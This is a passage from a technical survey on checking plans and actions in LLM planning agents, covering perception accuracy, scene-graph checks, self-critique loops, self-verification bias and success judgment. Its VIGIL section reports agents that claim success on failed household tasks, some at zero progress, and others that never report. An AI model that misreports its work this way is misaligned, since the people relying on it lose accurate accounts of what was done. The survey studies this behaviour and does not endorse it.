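A model must answer about 99.5% of questions correctly to have a 90% chance of getting through 20 without an error. GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, comes close to that accuracy in Blocksworld but not in the household domain.

| GPT-5.2 answering questions | Simple | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
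| Blocksworld, answers right | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| Blocksworld, problems solved | 96% | 76% | 36% |
| Household, answers right | 65% | 76% | 82% |
| Household, problems solved | 16% | 0% | 0% |

At 82% accuracy, seven answers are all correct only about a quarter of the time. In the household tasks, accuracy rises with difficulty even though success falls. One possible reason is that accuracy is measured over whatever questions came up, and the same few questions can recur many times in a run that gets stuck.

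The formula is only a rough guide, because errors are not independent. On the hard Blocksworld problems, several models got 98% of their answers right. If their errors were independent, they would complete an 8-move plan about 32% of the time and a 15-move plan about 12% of the time, even ignoring the initial round of questions. Their actual success rates ranged from 4% for Qwen3-VL 8B to 60% for InternVL3.5 38B. Rounding hides some differences in accuracy, but probably not enough to explain that gap.

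Wrong answers matter more when an action depends on them. The models also answer questions about which columns are to the left or right of others, but no action depends on those. A block can move only if it is clear, and whether a block is clear was the hardest question in Blocksworld, with some models close to guessing. In the household scenes, even the best models scored below 90% on whether something was open, within reach or next to something else. Some models also favor one answer. Molmo and AyaVision tend to answer "yes" and DeepSeek-VL2 "no", so they make more mistakes when the opposite answer is correct.

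Errors also cluster because many questions share one picture. If the robot's arm hides a block, every answer about that block may be wrong. For the same accuracy, clustering makes an error-free run more likely. Suppose a run has four questions about each of five pictures, and the model gets either all four right or all four wrong for each picture. At 95% accuracy, the chance of an error-free run is 0.95⁵, or 77%. If the errors were independent, it would be 0.95²⁰, or 36%.

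The drawback is that asking again helps less. A majority vote over five answers would raise 95% accuracy to 99.9% if errors were independent, but accuracy stays at 95% if the model misreads the picture in the same way every time. ViPlan's settings make the models' output repeatable, so a model that answers a question about a picture wrongly should give the same wrong answer when asked again.

*Robot Planning and Situation Handling with Active Perception* (2026) words each question five ways and takes a majority vote, which can correct errors caused by phrasing. When the answers agree, it also checks whether the view is good enough to trust them, and looks for a better viewpoint if it isn't. *PLanAR* (2026) checks preconditions and effects one by one using a shoulder camera. If its model rejects a proposed grasp, the robot takes a closer look with a wrist camera, which can correct errors that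 rewording a question about the first image would not fix.

Merler and colleagues attribute much of the household difficulty to vague conditions such as "next to". To make conditions clearer, *TANDEM* (2026) requires a model that invents a new one to also describe what must be visible in the image for it to be true. *PDDL-ART* (2026) tests whether models, including GPT-5.5, can tell which conditions a picture could settle. One of its tasks is an oil change, which starts and ends with the cap screwed onto the engine. The planner needs a condition such as "the cap has been opened once", which a photograph of a fastened cap can't show.

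### Comparing scenes instead of listing conditions

All of these methods need a list of preconditions written by a person or a model. *Towards Failure-Resilient Lifelong Learning Agents through Scene Graph-Guided Proactive Replanning* (Yu, Chae and colleagues, 2026) replaces the list with a memory of earlier scenes that suited the same action. If the present scene is similar enough to one of them, the robot performs the action.

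The comparison uses scene graphs, in which each object is a node with a state, such as "open", and each spatial relation, such as "inside", is a labelled edge. The robot builds a graph from its colour and depth cameras before each action. It then takes the average of three similarity scores:

S = (S_node + S_edge + S_struc) / 3

S_node measures how well the objects and their states match, with a penalty for extra or missing objects. S_edge is the number of matching relations divided by the number of distinct relations across both graphs. S_struc falls when an object has more or fewer relations than before. In the experiments, the robot acts if S is at least 0.85 for some remembered scene. Otherwise, GPT-4o reads descriptions of the scenes and judges whether the action can go ahead. If so, the robot stores the new scene and acts. If not, GPT-4o explains what is wrong and writes a new plan.

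Suppose the robot's task is to put a mug in a coffee machine, and its stored scene contains just those two objects and one relation between them. Now there is also a cup inside the machine. Two of three objects match, so S_node is at most 0.67, and one of two relations matches, so S_edge is 0.5. Even if S_struc were a perfect 1, S would be only 0.72. GPT-4o then identifies the cup as an obstacle and plans to remove it.

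A loaf of bread on top of the machine would lower the score by just as much, although it blocks nothing. The similarity score treats everything in the remembered scene as a requirement, so GPT-4o has to work out which differences matter. In a crowded kitchen, the score can also stay high despite a difference that matters. If 20 objects and 30 relations match, one extra cup leaves S above 0.95, and the robot acts without asking. Yu and colleagues limit this risk by building graphs around what is relevant to the action.

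The memory starts empty, and the robot adds a scene when GPT-4o approves it, before the action has run. The paper describes these scenes as successful demonstrations, but a scene that GPT-4o wrongly approves can lead it to repeat the mistake later. Storing scenes only after the action had worked would avoid most of these repeated mistakes.

On 150 failure cases in simulated kitchens, the method completed 79% of the tasks. GPT-4o completed 50% when it judged the images directly before each action, and a system that checked after each action and then replanned completed 67%. Checking images beforehand was therefore worse than waiting for the failure, unless the model had a structured description to work from. Structured descriptions also helped in a test on 30 failures of a real robot arm, where GPT-4o detected 57% of the failures from images and 77% from scene graphs. When the prompt also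 listed the objects present, those rates rose to 80% and 83%.

The method still relies heavily on the language model's explanation of what was wrong. Without it, the success rate on another set of 100 failure cases fell from 76% to 38%. The scene comparison detected 94% of the failures in that set, but every case contained a failure, so a system that always reported one would have scored 100%. The experiments don't measure how often the method stops a robot that could safely have continued.

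## Self-critique of a whole plan before acting

A plan can fail at its ninth action because of something its sixth action did. A robot that compares each action with the current scene discovers this only after carrying out eight steps, some of which it may be unable to undo. Many agents therefore have the language model review its whole plan before they act on any of it. In the usual self-critique loop, the same model does all the work:

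1. The model receives the rules, the starting state and the goal, and writes a plan.
2. A separate prompt gives the model the problem and the plan, and asks whether the plan is correct.
3. If the model approves the plan, the loop stops and the agent uses it.
4. Otherwise, the criticism goes into a new planning prompt, usually along with the failed plans, and the loop starts again. It gives up after a set number of rounds.

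No program or simulator checks the plan, so the loop relies entirely on the model's verdict in step 2. If the model accepts a wrong plan, the loop ends with that plan. The model may also reject a correct plan, which is then discarded for one that may be worse.

### Why checking should be easier

Self-critique is meant to help because checking a plan should take less work than finding one. If an agent has five possible actions at every step, there are 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, possible ten-step plans. Checking one of them takes only ten precondition checks and ten state updates.

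In a small Blocksworld problem, block A is on block B, B is on the table, and the goal is to have B on A. A hasty plan is to pick up B and then stack it on A. Picking up a block requires that the block be on the table with nothing on top of it, and that the hand be empty. B is on the table and the hand is empty, but A is on top of B, so the plan fails at its first action.

This mistake is easy to miss because only one of the two actions' five preconditions, "B is clear", is false. A critic that overlooks it and assumes the first action worked will find that the second action is possible and that the goal holds at the end.

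A correct plan moves A out of the way first:

| Action | What it requires | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Lift A off B | A on B, A clear, hand empty | Holding A; B on the table and clear |
| Put down A | Holding A | A and B on the table, both clear; hand empty |
| Pick up B | B on the table, B clear, hand empty | Holding B; A on the table and clear |
| Stack B on A | Holding B, A clear | B on A, B clear, A on the table; hand empty |

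Valmeekam and colleagues in Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University doubt that the argument applies to language models. The amount of work matters for a program that carries out the checking procedure, but they think a language model does something closer to approximate retrieval, recalling and adapting text that resembles the prompt. If so, a short procedure doesn't help, because the model doesn't follow it. Judging a plan could even be harder for such a model than writing one, if its training data contained many plans and few careful reviews of wrong ones.

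Blocksworld also gives the critic less of an advantage than most planning problems do. Anyone can solve a Blocksworld problem by putting every block on the table and then building the goal from the bottom up. The plan may be longer than necessary, but finding it takes no search.

Theoretical results are mixed on whether these models can learn to check plans at all. In *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans*, Sarrof, Du and colleagues (2026) studied transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They proved that a transformer trained to check short plans can also check longer ones if each effect of an action always changes something. Blocksworld meets this condition. For example, picking up a block always fills an empty hand, so a model can work out whether the hand is empty by counting how often the plan has filled and emptied it, which transformers can learn to do.

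Counting fails when an action can leave a fact unchanged. Suppose an agent is allowed to shut a fridge that is already shut. The fridge starts shut, and the plan opens it, shuts it twice and opens it again. Because there are as many openings as shuttings, counting gives the wrong answer that the fridge is shut, when the last action left it open. Sarrof and colleagues proved that some planning worlds of this kind fall outside the class of problems for which their method predicts success on longer plans. A program such as VAL handles both kinds of world equally easily, so how easily a program can check a plan doesn't show how easily a transformer can. These results concern models trained for the task, and don't show how well a general model like GPT-4 checks plans.

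### GPT-4 as its own critic

In 2023, Valmeekam and colleagues tested the loop on 100 random Blocksworld problems. GPT-4 wrote each plan after seeing one solved example. It also acted as critic, receiving the rules, the problem and the plan but no examples, and its feedback was unrestricted. The loop ran for up to 15 rounds. In a separate set of runs, the plan validator VAL replaced GPT-4 as critic. VAL also scored all the final plans.

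| Method | Final plans correct | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 writes one plan | 40% | 1.00 |
| GPT-4 criticises its own plans | 55% | 3.48 |
| VAL criticises GPT-4's plans | 88% | 4.18 |

Self-critique improved the plans by 15 points, compared with 48 for VAL. Its weakness was false acceptance, since GPT-4 approved 38 of the 45 wrong final plans as well as 54 of the 55 correct ones. As a result, 41% of the 92 plans it approved would have failed.

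The group then extended the test to three more kinds of problem in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024). In Game of 24, the player has to make 24 from four numbers using arithmetic. Graph colouring requires colouring the points of a network so that no two linked points match. Mystery Blocksworld has the same rules as Blocksworld but disguises the names. For example, putting down a block becomes "succumb" and holding one becomes "pain".

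They used 100 problems of each kind. In the table, "sound critic" means a conventional program checked each answer and reported the first error to GPT-4. In the last column, GPT-4 received only the original prompt on each try, with no criticism or record of its failed attempts, until a program accepted an answer or 15 tries had passed.

| | One answer | Self-critique | Sound critic | Repeated tries, sound verifier |
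|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 38% | 28% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 37% | 40% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 87% | 68% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 8% | 9% |

Self-critique lowered the score in three of the four domains, but only the drop in graph colouring is large enough to comfortably rule out chance. The Blocksworld scores of 40% and 55% are identical to those from 2023. The paper builds on the group's earlier workshop results, so these scores probably come from the same runs rather than a repeat of the experiment.

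Repeated tries kept most of the benefit of a sound critic, and with 25 tries the scores rose to 42%, 44%, 72% and 14%. Extra tries helped only because a program could identify a correct answer. When Stechly and colleagues instead took the most common of 15 answers, GPT-4 scored 42% in Blocksworld, about the same as with a single answer. They conclude that the content of the criticism matters little and the gains come mainly from having enough guesses and a sound verifier.

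That conclusion is too strong for Blocksworld. Knowing which precondition failed probably does help a model repair a plan, at least when the names are familiar. When VAL reported to GPT-4 only that a plan was wrong, the loop solved 60% of problems. When VAL also named the first impossible action and its unmet preconditions, the loop solved 87%. The 2023 experiment found a smaller difference on 50 problems, 74% versus 86%.

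Stechly and colleagues also had GPT-4 judge a large set of answers one at a time, which shows how self-critique can make results worse.

| | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 10.4% | 20.7% |
| Graph colouring | 6.5% | 95.8% |
| Blocksworld | 18.55% | 15.48% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 0.5% | 97.09% |

In graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld, GPT-4 rejected almost every proposed answer, so the self-critique loop discarded correct answers and usually ran out of rounds on a later, worse one. Its written criticisms were also unreliable. In graph colouring it cited edges that didn't exist in the graph, and in the planning domains it often misjudged whether a precondition held. In Game of 24 it sometimes calculated that an expression equalled 24 and still marked it wrong.

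A critic's overall accuracy can be misleading when most of the plans are wrong. GPT-4 judged 79.6% of the Mystery Blocksworld plans correctly, but 79.4% of the plans were wrong, so a critic that rejected every plan would have scored almost the same. In graph colouring, rejecting everything would have scored 76.4%, compared with GPT-4's 72.4%.

### How one critic can have two error rates

For Blocksworld, the first paper reports a false acceptance rate of 84% for GPT-4, and the second reports 19%. The rates differ because the papers count different plans.

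The 84% covers only the last plan the loop produced for each problem. The loop normally replaces a wrong plan if the critic rejects it but stops if the critic approves it, so nearly all the wrong plans left at the end are ones the critic approved. The 19% comes from 500 plans that GPT-4 judged individually, with every verdict counted. It accepted 64 of the 345 wrong plans.

The lower rate is the better measure of a single verdict, but even that rate is enough to ruin a loop. Suppose the model can't solve a certain problem, so every plan it writes is wrong, and the critic accepts each wrong plan with probability f. If the verdicts are independent, the chance that the critic accepts some wrong plan within n tries is

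1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With f = 0.1855 and n = 15, the probability that the critic makes at least one mistake during the loop is 1 − 0.8145¹⁵, or about 95%.

| Wrong plans accepted, per verdict | After 1 try | After 5 tries | After 15 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18.55% | 19% | 64% | 95% |
| 5% | 5% | 23% | 54% |
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 14% |

The two papers don't conflict, because by the same formula, a critic that accepted only about 12% of wrong plans per verdict would accept at least one within 15 tries on 84% of the unsolvable problems.

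In practice, the critic's verdicts in different rounds aren't fully independent. If the model keeps writing the same wrong plan and the critic keeps rejecting it for the same reason, further rounds add little to either the risk of accepting a wrong plan or the chance of finding a correct one.

On problems that the model can sometimes solve, the loop does better. Let p be the chance that a plan is right and g the chance that the critic rejects a right one. The share of approved plans that are right is then

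p(1 − g) / [p(1 − g) + (1 − p)f]

With GPT-4's Blocksworld figures (p = 0.4, f = 0.1855 and g = 0.1548), the formula gives 75% as the share of approved plans that are correct. In the 2023 loop, the share was only 59%. The most likely reason for the gap is that problems vary in difficulty, whereas the formula uses the same p for all of them. GPT-4 solved some problems on the first attempt but produced no correct plan for 28 of 100 even after 25 tries, so any plan the critic approved for those 28 was wrong.

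### Working through every step

Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, report much better results. The researchers, from Google DeepMind, published in December 2025 but used models from October 2024, mainly Gemini 1.5 Pro. Their planning prompt included 16 solved examples. Their critic's prompt gave the formal rules and a procedure for each action in the plan:

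1. Take the action's preconditions from the rules.
2. Check whether they are met.
3. Apply the action and write out the resulting state.

The prompt instructed the model not to skip any steps and to end by stating that the plan was correct, was wrong, or didn't reach the goal. The loop allowed up to ten rounds of criticism and revision.

On 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, Gemini's first plan was right 49.8% of the time. Self-critique raised accuracy to 85.5%. This rose to 89.3% when the critic's prompt also contained eight worked examples and the critic took the majority of five verdicts on each plan. With the plan validator VAL as a perfect critic, or "oracle", the loop reached 91.5%, so self-critique achieved nearly all the improvement possible with this planner.

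One of the paper's examples shows the procedure finding errors that depend on earlier steps. Blocks b5, b2, b1 and b4 form a tower, listed from top to bottom, and b3 is on the table. The goal is to have b3 on b2 and b2 on b5, with b1 still on b4. The first plan puts b3 on b2 in step 6 and calls for picking up b2 in step 9. The critic rejects the plan because b2 isn't clear. Its critique also includes the false claim that b2 isn't on the table, although step 4 put it there.

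The second plan tries to remove b3 from b2 first, but by then b5 is on b3, and the critic notices. The third reaches the goal after six steps and then carries on, trying to pick up b1 from the table although b1 is on b4. The critic catches this too. In the last check, the plan lifts b1 off b4 and puts it straight back, and the critic approves it. Those two actions are pointless but legal, so the verdict is right. (Above this check the paper prints the first plan again, apparently by mistake.)

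Bohnet and colleagues removed parts of the critic's prompt one after another to find out which instructions mattered. They used 1,000 larger problems, with three to seven blocks, and gave the critic no worked examples. Each row has one more part removed.

| Critic's prompt | First plan right | Final plan right | Model calls per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, three-step procedure, "verify each action" | 55.7% | 79.5% | 6.1 |
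| Rules removed | 56.0% | 74.4% | 5.8 |
| Three-step procedure also removed | 55.2% | 64.0% | 4.1 |
| "Verify each action" also removed | 56.1% | 57.5% | 3.4 |

The last version still asks the model to evaluate the plan carefully and to reason in writing, but it improves the plans by only about one point, probably because a critic without a procedure approves plans too soon. Each round takes one call to write the plan and one to judge it, so the number of calls implies that this version stopped after an average of 1.7 plans, compared with three for the full prompt.

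Removing the three-step procedure caused the largest drop, about ten points. This removed the precondition check and the written state together, so the experiment can't separate their contributions. They probably depend on each other. In the example, the critic could detect that b2 wasn't clear in step 9 only by tracking what step 6 had done.

Removing the rules lowered the score by only five points, perhaps because Gemini had already learned them in training. Blocksworld is one of the best-known planning problems, and the drop would presumably be larger for a critic working without the rules of an unfamiliar world.

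In a further experiment, Bohnet and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro the critique templates from Stechly and colleagues' study, with one solved planning example instead of 16.

| Problem written in | Reasoning before the verdict | First plan right | After self-critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | No | 18.5% | 19.2% |
| English | Yes | 20.3% | 29.7% |
| PDDL | No | 40.3% | 47.3% |
| PDDL | Yes | 39.2% | 65.0% |

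The newer model gained almost nothing from self-critique when given the old template in English, so the change of model can't by itself explain the improvement since 2023. Much of the improvement comes from formal notation and written reasoning.

This partly answers the retrieval objection. A model may well approve a plan because it resembles correct ones, and the shortest prompts seem to allow this. But if the prompt makes the model work through the checking procedure in writing, the procedure's simplicity does help.

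### What the better critic still misses

The gains extended beyond Blocksworld and Gemini. In Logistics, where trucks and planes deliver packages, accuracy rose from 60.7% to 93.2%, compared with 95.0% with an oracle. On harder Logistics problems it rose from 18.9% to 32.8%, compared with 38.8% with an oracle. In Blocksworld, Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved from 68.0% to 89.5% and GPT-4o from 42.8% to 64.2%, but Gemma 2 27B, a smaller open model, didn't improve.

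False acceptance was still the most common error, and false rejections were rare. The problem was worse on larger tasks. In tests with up to seven blocks, self-critique reached 79.5%, 13 points below the oracle. Gemini 1.5 Pro's best Blocksworld result was 89.3%, on the smaller problems. Even there, more than one in ten plans was wrong, and the agent had no way to tell which.

On the larger problems, taking the majority of five verdicts on each plan raised accuracy from 79.7% to 84.6%. Two verdicts did about as well, at 84.5%, because a tie counted as a rejection, so both had to approve. Independent verdicts would produce a similar pattern. If each had GPT-4's 18.55% chance of accepting a wrong plan, two would both accept it 3.4% of the time, and at least three out of five would accept it 4.7% of the time.

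Results in Mystery Blocksworld were much weaker, at 22.3% without critique and 37.8% with critique and voting. The loop reached only 37.3% with an oracle, so the critic wasn't the main obstacle. Even with perfect feedback, Gemini 1.5 Pro often couldn't write a correct plan under the disguised names. This limits agents too, since a loop can't select a correct plan that the model never writes.

The tests also gave the critic complete rules and a complete starting state. A household agent would often lack some of this information, and the three-step procedure has no instruction for unknown facts. If the model assumes there is milk in the closed fridge, a plan to take it passes every step. Like VAL, the critic can't detect errors in the description it receives. Only feedback from the environment, including coded checks while the plan runs, can expose them.

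### When the critic shares the planner's mistakes

Repeated verdicts from one model are unlikely to be independent. A model that misunderstands a rule when it writes a plan may misunderstand it in the same way when it checks the plan. Researchers have measured this effect mainly outside planning, by comparing how a model judges its own errors with how it judges other models' errors.

*Verification Mirage* (2026) had six models judge wrong answers to questions about medical images. The answers came from all six models, and the verifiers weren't told which model had written each one. After adjusting for how lenient each verifier was and how hard each error was to spot, all six verifiers had 2.3 to 8.5 times higher odds of accepting a wrong answer when it was their own. At those ratios, a verifier that accepts 20% of other models' wrong answers would accept 37% to 68% of its own.

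Models may become more likely to accept their own wrong answers as they improve. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models on nine benchmarks, including Sudoku, logic and mathematics but no planning. It measured how much accuracy rises when only the answers a verifier approves are kept. This gain was smallest when a model checked its own answers and largest when the verifier came from a different family of models. Models that solved more problems were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or other models in their family. This may be partly because a strong model's remaining errors are more convincing. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test of advanced mathematics, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 all found errors more easily in the weakest model's work. Gemini caught errors least often in its own work.

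A critic may also fail to use information present in its own activations. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of small open models as they judged answers to planning questions. The classifier correctly judged whether an answer was valid 66% of the time on average, compared with 50% for the models' own verdicts.

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) evaluated an agent whose critic used the same model as the agent itself. The critic reviewed each action before the agent took it, rather than a whole plan. An action with an unmet precondition ended the attempt. The experiment ran four older models that don't produce long reasoning, including GPT-4o, on 40 solvable tasks each.

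Adding the critic barely changed how often unmet preconditions ended an attempt (67% without it, 66% with it). The critic rejected many proposals, and each rejection used up one of a limited number of calls, so 15.0% of attempts ran out of calls, compared with 0.6% without the critic. No model solved more tasks with the critic, and GPT-4o solved slightly fewer (35% with it, 40% without), though that difference could be due to chance. The critic received the same history as the agent and couldn't observe the current state, so it had no new evidence for correcting mistakes about that state.

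The study also included ten tasks that have no solution. The agents with a critic recognised none of them as unsolvable in 40 attempts, and those without one recognised five. These tasks are the extreme case of the repeated-checking problem, because any plan the critic approves is wrong.

Another method in the same study reviewed whole plans, but only for unknown names, wrongly ordered arguments and formatting. It never improved a model's score by more than five points. This is unsurprising, since 89% of the failed plans written in advance contained an action whose preconditions weren't met. Because of the earlier evidence against self-critique, Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues had restricted what the review covered, so their result doesn't test the procedure that worked for Bohnet and colleagues.

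### Reasoning models

Newer models are much better at judging plans. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) asked models whether plans from PlanBench, a benchmark that includes Blocksworld, were valid. GPT-5, set to use little reasoning, was right 99.59% of the time, compared with 80.37% for GPT-4o.

The published percentages are consistent with GPT-5 making two errors in about 490 plans, accepting one wrong plan and rejecting one correct plan. It would then have accepted about one in 200 wrong plans, compared with nearly one in five for GPT-4 in Stechly and colleagues' test. At that rate, the chance of accepting at least one wrong plan in 15 independent tries is about 7%. But this estimate rests on a single mistake, and the true rate could be several times higher. GPT-5 was also judging plans supplied by the benchmark rather than its own.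 If it accepts its own errors more readily, as models do in other fields, it would do worse in a self-critique loop.

GPT-4o's errors were mostly false rejections. It rejected 32% of the valid plans and accepted only about 3% of the invalid ones. By contrast, the GPT-4 critic of 2023 accepted too many invalid plans.

Planning itself has improved just as much. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested models on 360 new problems, many of them far larger than those in the self-critique studies. Some of the Blocksworld problems had hundreds of blocks. The models wrote their plans without tools, and VAL checked them.

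| Problems solved, out of 360 | Ordinary names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Best conventional planner | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more problems than the best conventional planner, and random names lowered its score by only 14 problems. Familiarity may have helped, because even with random names it consistently recognised Blocksworld and three of the other seven worlds from their structure. But in the four worlds it never identified, its score fell by only seven problems in total.

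A critic has little left to correct on easier problems. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash alone solved about 97% of problems across four PlanBench sets, including a disguised Blocksworld, with similar scores on each set. GPT-4 had solved 4% on Mystery Blocksworld. The low Mystery Blocksworld scores in earlier self-critique studies were therefore due to the limits of those models, and the remaining room for improvement is on much harder tasks.

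If a planner already gets 97 of 100 plans right, a poor critic would do more harm than good. A critic with GPT-4's Blocksworld error rates would reject about 15 of the correct plans and catch two or three wrong ones. A critic with GPT-5's error rates would reject almost none of the correct plans, but it could still lead to at most three corrections.

Reasoning models also do much of their checking before they give an answer. Lu and colleagues searched models' solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and "that's wrong", and found them in 96% of outputs from Qwen3 and 73% from DeepSeek's reasoning models, but in only 1% to 2% from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. They suggest that a separate round of self-critique adds little for the newer models because these models have already checked their work. This fits the finding in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* that judging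 a whole plan draws on the same ability as testing single actions and updating the state, and that this ability improves with model size and longer written reasoning.

None of these studies compares a reasoning model's plans with and without a separate self-critique loop. A fair comparison would have to give the model without the loop the same amount of extra reasoning. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) finds that almost all new systems base their critique on an outside signal, such as the result of running code or a solver's output, and that papers on pure self-correction have become rare.

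## Judging whether an action or task has succeeded

After a robot closes its gripper on a milk carton, it needs to check whether it is holding the milk. If the carton slipped and the robot doesn't detect this, it records "holding milk" as true and then tries to pour, even though the precondition for pouring is not met.

An agent can check effects after each action, as DKPROMPT did with its questions about images, but it also has to judge whether the whole task is done. A later step may reveal a mistake about one action, but wrongly judging the whole task done is harder to recover from, because the agent stops working and falsely reports success to whoever asked for the milk.

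### A second GPT-4 as judge

In *Voyager*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) used a second instance of GPT-4 to judge whether a Minecraft agent had completed its tasks. GPT-4 proposes a task, such as crafting a stone shovel, then writes and runs a program for it. The second instance receives the task and a text description of the agent's current state, including its inventory, equipment, health, position and surroundings. If it judges that the program failed, it suggests how to complete the task.

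A program that passes goes into a library of skills, which later programs can call. If a program fails, the agent adds the criticism to the prompt for the next version. After four failed rounds, the agent moves on to another task.

Without this check, the agent discovered 73% fewer items, a larger loss than from removing either of the other kinds of feedback, game messages and program errors. The agent clearly needs some way to decide when to move on and when to try again, but the comparison doesn't measure how often GPT-4's verdicts were right. Wang and colleagues mention one kind of mistake, in which the judge didn't count spider string in the inventory as a sign that the agent had beaten a spider. A false rejection like this wastes a few attempts, but a false acceptance could do more damage by adding a faulty program to the library for other programs to use.

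Most of these verdicts were probably easy, since the inventory list shows, for example, whether the agent has made a stone shovel. The version of GPT-4 available to the researchers couldn't accept images, so a person looked at structures such as houses and critiqued them.

### Finishing a task and reporting it

A household robot has to make the same judgment from its camera images. *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, May 2026) introduced VIGIL, a benchmark that scores this judgment separately from the task itself. It has 1,000 episodes in simulated homes, and the main comparison covers 20 models.

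At each step, the agent receives one colour image from its own viewpoint. It can move, look up or down, interact with whatever is at a chosen point in the image, or end the episode with a report. It isn't told whether an action worked. Its only memory is the text of the last 20 turns, so it can't look back at earlier images.

Half of the episodes test one ability at a time: clicking on a named object, walking up to it, finding an object that is out of sight, or saying what state an object is in. The other half combine abilities, such as finding a fridge and opening it, or moving an obstacle first. The agent has 5 to 40 steps, depending on the kind of task.

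The report has to include a status such as "success", "fail", "open" or "off". A program compares it with the simulator's hidden state, which gives two scores for each episode:

- W (world completion) is 1 if the final state satisfies the goal, and 0 otherwise.
- B (benchmark success) is 1 if W is 1, the agent has ended the episode with a report, and the report matches the final state. Otherwise it is 0.

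An agent that turns on a lamp and then keeps moving around until its steps run out gets W = 1 and B = 0. An agent that fails and reports "fail" gets 0 for both, as does one that fails but claims success. B alone therefore can't measure honesty, and Chen and colleagues also count false reports and missing reports.

| Model | W | B | Failed episodes reported as "success" | Completed episodes with no report |
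|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7% | 56.4% | 53% | 0.7% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 40.4% | 37.1% | 59% | 4.2% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 39.9% | 17.4% | 8% | 50.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.2% | 24.7% | 43% | 1.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.2% | 21.1% | 87% | 6.0% |

ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.8 completed 404 tasks and InternVL3.5-38B, an open model, completed 399. Doubao correctly reported 371 of its completed tasks, but InternVL correctly reported only 174. On an ordinary benchmark that required the agent to stop at the right moment, InternVL would get less than half of Doubao's score, and the score would not show that it had done the physical work about as well.

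The episodes about an object's state test judgment most directly, because the object is in view from the start and the agent only has to say whether it is open or closed, or on or off. Here, W means that the object's state is still visible when the episode ends. In those episodes, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered correctly 95% of the time, GPT-5.4 78% and Claude Sonnet 4 62%, compared with 50% for guessing.

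In one of these episodes, the agent has to say whether a microwave is open, and it is closed. From the same first image, Gemini and GPT-5.4 correctly reported "closed", while Doubao reported "open". Claude Sonnet 4 turned away from the microwave, walked forward and then reported "closed" based on what it identified as a blue microwave on a counter. The answer was correct, but the actual microwave was no longer in view, so this counted as a false report.

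Some errors have more to do with the answer format than with judgment. RoboBrain2.5-4B, a small model trained for robotics, scored 94.4% on W and zero on B in these episodes because it only ever reported "success" or "fail".

### False reports and missing reports

GPT-5.4 ended 54.0% of all its episodes with a report that didn't match the hidden state, and Claude Sonnet 4 ended 69.9% that way. InternVL instead used up its steps without reporting in 66.1% of episodes.

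GPT-5.4's count of 540 false reports probably overstates how often it misjudged the world. Of these reports, 302 claimed success. At most 35 more were wrong answers about an object's state, since it was right in 90 of the 125 episodes that required such an answer. Many of the remaining 200 or so were probably labels such as "open" in tasks where the scoring rules only accept a claim of success or failure. For example, in the tasks where it had to approach an object and interact with it, GPT-5.4 reached the goal 13 times but received credit for only one, although it almost never finished a task without reporting. False claims of success, which occurred in 30% of all episodes, are a safer measure of its misjudgments.

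Chen and colleagues then looked at how far the agent had got when it falsely claimed success. Their simulator scores progress from 0 to 1, using measures such as the distance to the target and whether the right object has changed state. Across the ten models they analysed in detail, 65% to 88% of false success reports came at exactly zero progress (72% for GPT-5.4), and very few came when a task was nearly complete.

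This rules out near misses as the main explanation, but an agent that made zero progress may still have tried the task. It would presumably make no progress if it clicked on the wrong object, mistook it for the right one and reported success. GPT-5.4 clicked on the correct object in only 30% of the clicking tasks, so some of its 302 false claims may have been honest mistakes of this kind.

Chen and colleagues do not decide between two explanations for the false reports. The model may misjudge the state and believe that it has finished, or it may use the report as its default way to exit an episode, whatever the evidence shows. VIGIL records only behaviour, and the false reports would be the same in either case.

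The prompt doesn't seem to be responsible. It normally includes two warnings against claiming success merely because the scene looks right. Removing both and rerunning 20 open-weight configurations changed W by at most 3.5 points and B by at most 4.8. Models that had tended not to report still tended not to. The test didn't include the closed models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

InternVL reached the goal in 399 episodes but made no report in 201 of them, mostly continuing to move around instead of stopping. More steps probably wouldn't have helped, since models that reported correctly took only one or two steps on average to do so.

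Ending every InternVL episode with an automatic "success" would have raised its B from 17.4% to 29.1%. It would also have produced a false claim in every failed episode, but those claims would not have lowered B. For most other models the rule lowered B, because "success" is never a correct answer when the question is whether a microwave is open.

False reports and missing reports can trade off against each other. Qwen3-VL-32B comes in an ordinary version and one that reasons at length before it acts. The ordinary version failed to report in 42% of the episodes it had completed, and the reasoning version in only 7%. But the reasoning version was also more likely to end an episode with a report when the goal wasn't met (55% against 42%). It completed fewer tasks (30.7% against 39.2%) but had a higher B (26.4% against 18.9%). The two versions also differ in their training, so the comparison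 doesn't show that reasoning caused these differences.

### What feedback about actions repaired

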